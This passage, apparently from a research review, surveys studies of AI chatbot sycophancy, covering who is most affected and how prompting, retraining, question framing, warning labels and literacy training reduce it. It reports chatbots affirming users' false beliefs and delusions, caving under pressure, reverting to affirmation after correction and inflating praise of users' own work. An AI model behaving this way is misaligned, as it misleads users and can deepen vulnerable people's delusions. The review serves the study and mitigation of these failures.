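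Teenagers are the largest group missing from the experiments. Nearly a third of American teenagers say they have talked with an AI instead of a person about something serious, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite. Teenagers may be more susceptible because they have less experience to check an assistant's answers against, and many are still forming their views of themselves. But the participants in the quarrel experiments were 38 on average, and Batista and Griffiths recruited only adults. The chat logs of delusional users don't provide clear evidence about teenagers either, since only four of the 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues gave their age, and those four were between 30 and 55.

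### A small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, because its effects remained after they accounted for people's traits. Chandra and colleagues' simulations support this in principle, since even their ideal reasoner could become certain of a falsehood. Clinicians tend to emphasize a smaller group. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens when a person's vulnerabilities and intensive use combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and errors.

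An average effect can't show that everyone was affected. If certainty rises by 4 points on average, everyone may have gained 4 points, or one person in ten may have gained 40 while the rest gained nothing. Researchers could look for the second pattern in data they already have, because it would make people's ratings more spread out. If the standard deviation started at 20 points, a uniform rise would leave it unchanged, while the uneven rise would increase it to about 23.

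The two views can also be reconciled, because a small effect on everyone can cause serious harm to a few. Suppose the strength of a paranoid suspicion follows a bell curve in a population of a million, and the suspicion becomes a clinical problem at three standard deviations above average. About 1,350 people would be past that point. If chatbots strengthened everyone's suspicion by 0.15 standard deviations, roughly the increase in certainty in the 30-task experiment, the number would rise to about 2,190. The 840 new cases would all be people who were already close to the threshold, even though everyone responded equally.

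People who were already ill could look unusually susceptible in hospital records even if affirmation affected them no more than anyone else. This would explain why experiments have found few traits that change how strongly people respond, while the records mostly describe such patients. But vulnerable people may also respond much more strongly, especially over weeks of conversation, and ordinary trials include too few of them to tell.

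A trial could separate the two explanations by recruiting equal numbers of people with high and low scores on a questionnaire about unusual beliefs, so that it included enough high scorers even though they are rare. A chatbot could affirm a harmless mistake, such as the open-fridge plan, and correct it at the end. If both groups became equally sure of the mistake, high scorers would be at risk mainly because they were already close to a harmful belief. If the high scorers became much surer, affirmation itself would be more dangerous for them.

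## What weakens the effect, and do users accept it?

Changing how an assistant replies, or how a user phrases a request, makes replies less sycophantic. But researchers have tested most of these changes only on models, so it's uncertain how much they affect people's confidence. Warning people about flattery lowers their opinion of the assistant but does little to change what they believe. Users dislike an assistant that openly disagrees with them, but they don't seem to want more flattery than they already get.

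### Telling the model not to go along with the user

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to accommodate a user's belief unless it is true. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, using 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" from their own knowledge. They received each question alone, with the user's belief ("I think the answer is Yes"), or with both the belief and the instruction. They answered every version with and without step-by-step reasoning.

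The table shows what the instruction changed, in percentage points, compared with stating the belief alone.

| Model | Wrong answers when the user was wrong | Right answers when the user was wrong | Right answers when the user was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | −0.8 | +2.7 | −1.1 |
| Qwen with reasoning | −7.9 | +7.2 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek | −6.3 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek with reasoning | −4.1 | −3.2 | −6.7 |
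| Doubao | −9.3 | −4.3 | −10.2 |
| Doubao with reasoning | +0.4 | −4.5 | −3.6 |

The instruction reduced agreement with false beliefs in five of the six settings, but only Qwen gave more correct answers as a result. DeepSeek and Doubao instead said more often that they were uncertain. Without reasoning, these two models switched to "uncertain" on about a fifth of the questions they had answered correctly despite the user's mistake. All three models also confirmed fewer of users' true beliefs.

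Some of this drawback may come from the wording. Unlike the other versions, the instruction included rules about when to answer "uncertain", and those rules alone could have made the models more hesitant.

How much an assistant's agreement should raise a user's confidence depends on how much more often it agrees with true beliefs than with false ones. When users stated a belief, Qwen with reasoning agreed with 71.0% of the true ones and 41.4% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.7. With the instruction, the rates were 64.4% and 33.5%, a ratio of 1.9. By this measure, the instruction made agreement better evidence in five of the six settings, though often only slightly.

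Instructions can change social sycophancy more. Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-focused assistant to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. On a benchmark of personal advice, quarrels and questionable assumptions, it accepted the user's framing in 20% of replies, compared with 50% for the default assistant. It validated the user in 50% of replies, compared with 78%. The two scored almost the same on a general knowledge test (53.0% and 54.3%), but its questions didn't mention users' beliefs.

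The best evidence that such instructions also affect people comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's 30-task experiment, which compared two assistants that differed only in their instructions. People with opposite leanings ended up about 0.17 standard deviations further apart in confidence with the more sycophantic assistant than with the other, so removing the extra sycophancy weakens the effect on confidence. The experiment didn't test whether making an assistant less sycophantic than the default would weaken it further.

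Asking a model to be honest partway through a conversation may not have a lasting effect. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), simulated users made delusional claims to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Telling a model to "be honest" on the fourth turn made it push back, but it returned to affirming the user within a few turns. The model criticized the same claims correctly when it was given them outside the conversation.

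Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier affirmations outweigh a brief correction. This is untested, and most of the experiments used one model. But it fits the finding from the delusional chat logs that chatbots' messages had the most influence on their own later messages. If so, a standing instruction should work better than a single reminder. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-focused assistant had such an instruction and usually kept its correct answers under repeated pressure.

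### Retraining the model

Developers can also reduce sycophancy through training. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that versions of Google's PaLM agreed with obviously wrong sums when the user did, even though they could tell the sums were wrong when no user opinion was given. Further training on artificial examples prevented this. The training worked best when the researchers first removed claims that the model couldn't correctly identify as true or false, probably because a model can't learn to put facts before opinions when it doesn't have the facts.

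*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that the newer ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface, although substantial problems remained. Both models behaved quite differently through the programming interface (API) that most researchers use, so API test results can differ from what the public experiences.

Companies' chatbots also differ in how they respond to delusions. When researchers in New York and London simulated a user with signs of psychosis, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model responded more cautiously, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

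Sycophancy seems harder to fix on personal subjects. In a blog post, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Raters can't easily check answers on these subjects, which may be why training has made less difference.

All of these results describe models' behavior. None shows how much less sure people become when a company replaces one model with another.

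### Correcting the claim while acknowledging the person

An assistant can acknowledge what the woman with the fridge noticed without endorsing her plan. It could reply, "You're right that the air in front of an open fridge is cold. But the coils at the back give off more heat than the inside absorbs, so the kitchen will end up warmer."

The evidence for corrections that acknowledge the person is encouraging but indirect. *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories* reports that the AI conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% responded to each person's own evidence, which made participants feel heard. In the quarrel experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, so friendliness doesn't seem to cancel out criticism. Neither study compared a correction that acknowledged the person with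 an otherwise identical one that didn't.

Asking a model to be gentle can also make it give in to pressure. Naveed and Fain told their mildly sycophantic assistant to acknowledge the user's perspective before raising concerns, and to disagree very gently. When a simulated user pressured it, it ended with the right answer in 44.7% of cases, compared with 59.6% for the default assistant. Developers would probably have to ask separately for kindness and for firmness about facts. That should be possible, since Vennemeyer and colleagues could change a model's praise without changing how much it agreed.

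### Asking instead of telling

Users can reduce sycophancy by asking a question instead of stating a belief. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions on debatable subjects, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in certainty and perspective, then sent the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

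Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to statements scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale. Statements with "I am convinced" drew the most sycophancy, followed by those with "I believe" and then plain assertions.

The researchers then had models turn statements into questions before answering. Based on their estimates, the odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by the following amounts.

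| Change | Reduction in odds |
| --- | --- |
| An instruction not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| The model rewrites the statement as a question, then answers it | 62% |
| A separate model rewrites it and passes on only the question | 81% |

The last method probably works best because the model that answers never receives the user's opinion. Users can get the same benefit by leaving their opinion out. For example, the woman with the fridge could leave out her own view when she asks for advice about the flatmate who shut its door.

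| Form | Prompt |
| --- | --- |
| States a belief | "I'm convinced I was right to snap at my flatmate for closing the fridge. I was only trying to cool the kitchen." |
| Asks a neutral question | "One flatmate opened the fridge to cool the kitchen and the other closed it. The first one snapped at the second. Was that fair, and how might each of them see it?" |

An assistant that disagrees with the first prompt has to tell the writer that she behaved badly and that her conviction is mistaken. The second prompt doesn't reveal which flatmate is asking, so "yes" and "no" are equally polite, and a model that has learned to agree with users has no position to agree with. This prompt also asks for the other person's view, which affirming replies often leave out.

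Part of the difference that Dubois and colleagues measured comes from how they defined sycophancy. Their graders looked for excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences, which a reply can hardly show when the user hasn't expressed a view.

The questions used by Liu and colleagues avoid this problem because they have right answers. When the user was wrong, leaving the belief out lowered the share of wrong answers by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and setting. For Qwen with reasoning, the likelihood ratio was 2.1 when the question came alone, higher than when the user stated a belief, with or without an instruction to ignore it. In five of the six settings, the answer was better evidence when the belief was left out than when it was stated with that instruction.

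### Presenting the idea as someone else's

Earlier research described in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that first-person statements drew more sycophancy than third-person ones. Dubois and colleagues found only a small benefit from having a model rewrite "I believe" as "the user believes" before answering. The odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by about 21%. Attributing the idea to a stranger might help more, because "the user believes" still identifies the opinion as the user's.

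Naveed and Fain's feedback tests support this. Models judged arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a comment from the user. When the user claimed to have written the work, the default assistant's feedback became more positive in 79.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties. When the user denied writing it, the figure was 45.6%, close to the 50% expected if the comment made no difference. Saying "I really like" the work had a larger effect, making feedback more positive in 94.7% of comparisons. A user who wants honest feedback therefore has reason to hide both her authorship and her opinion of the work.

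Another check is to tell the story from the other person's side. If the assistant sides with the narrator in both versions, its support is weak evidence that the narrator is right. Naveed and Fain gave models 1,591 quarrels, each written from both points of view. In about a quarter of them, the default assistant found the narrator not at fault in both versions. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes similar research in which changing the pronouns or tone in an account of a quarrel could reverse a model's advice.

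### Asking for the opposing case

A user can also ask the AI why she might be wrong, since seeing opposing evidence can make people less sure. In the number game, examples that contradicted people's guesses lowered their confidence by about 20 points. In the machine-learning experiment by Bo and colleagues, one student recognized that the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because "I didn't ask for alternative ideas".

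But a sycophantic assistant will produce objections on request even when the user is right. If it can list five reasons against any belief, such a list is not evidence that a particular belief is false. Users would learn more by asking for the strongest evidence on each side and for something that could settle the question, such as a thermometer reading. Asking in a new conversation, without stored memories, may also help.

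### Labels and warnings

Labeling a message as written by AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author.

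The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The effect with the AI label differed from the effect without a label by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The labels also made no significant difference to people's confidence in their opinions. About nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, so these results weren't due to people ignoring the labels.

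The word "expert" may have made the AI label more reassuring than an ordinary one. Gallegos and colleagues also chose subjects on which few people had firm opinions, and they tested persuasive arguments rather than agreement with readers' existing beliefs. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) likewise found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

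*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested warnings about sycophancy. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict. The chatbot had instructions to treat their behavior as justified. During the chat, they saw one of three banners or none. The first only identified the chatbot as AI. The second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

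The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they lowered how right people felt by only 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and neither drop was statistically significant. People's willingness to repair the relationship didn't change significantly either.

The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and the confidence intervals for the two explicit warnings include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20. In the earlier live-chat experiment, affirming and disapproving chatbots produced a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations. The better warning would remove about a seventh of that difference by the best estimate, and about a third at the upper end of its confidence interval.

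The researchers suggest several reasons why the warnings had a weak effect. The warnings didn't reduce people's sense of being understood, which may be how affirmation influences them. People may also believe that flattery works on others but not on them, or knowing about the problem may give them a false sense of security.

Warnings can have more effect when they describe the AI as an opponent. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. People probably have more reason to resist an unwelcome argument than welcome agreement. In this case the warning did harm, because it made a false belief harder to correct.

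### Training in AI literacy

Teaching people to write better prompts seems to only partly improve the advice they get from AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people complete ranking tasks about survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants did this before and after training on either prompting in general or sycophancy in particular.

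When users' mistakes carried over into the assistant's replies, the advice and the final rankings were worse. After users took the training, the assistant copied their wrong rankings less directly, but their mistakes still influenced its advice. The training changed how people asked questions, which may make it more useful than a warning that only changes what they think of the assistant. But people can still easily include a wrong assumption in a carefully worded question if they don't know it's wrong.

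### Will people use a less affirming assistant?

The experiments seem to disagree about whether people want sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an affirming chatbot more than a disapproving one and were more willing to use it again. They warn that this preference could give companies a reason to keep their assistants sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that people did not prefer extra sycophancy and were no more likely to choose AI advice for tasks in which it pushed opinions further apart.

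Both findings can be true because they concern different amounts of affirmation. An assistant is more pleasant when it affirms people than when it disapproves of them. But if it already affirms them about as much as they like by default, adding more won't help and may annoy them.

Naveed and Fain's results fit this explanation because they cover a wider range. On one benchmark, the accuracy-focused assistant agreed with users' stated views 55% of the time, the default 72% and the strongly sycophantic version 90%. Users were more satisfied with the default than with the accuracy-focused assistant, but no more satisfied with the strongly sycophantic version than with the default.

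Default assistants may sit near this point because companies have trained them on users' ratings, and a company trying to please users would likely stop adding flattery when ratings stop improving. This would explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend toward greater sycophancy in newer models. But a company can overshoot, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

This is only partly reassuring, because commercial pressure could still stop companies from making assistants less sycophantic, even if it doesn't make them steadily more so. If a company moved its assistant from the default toward the accuracy-focused version, user satisfaction might fall immediately, while any improvement in users' beliefs would be hard to measure.

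People may also like the default simply because they are used to it. In that case, their tastes might adjust if assistants became less affirming. A trial could test this by giving people a more critical assistant for several months and checking whether their ratings recovered.

Assistants may also be able to disagree without losing users' approval, if users dislike the way an assistant disagrees rather than the disagreement itself. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, students rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas, and one said it "gave me ideas that I didn't think of before". Another distrusted the sycophantic chatbot's agreement so much that they would "rather have the chatbot be rude". These students were trying to fix a program and could see whether it improved. People discussing politics or a quarrel get no such feedback, so they may have less reason to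 value an assistant that tells them they are wrong.
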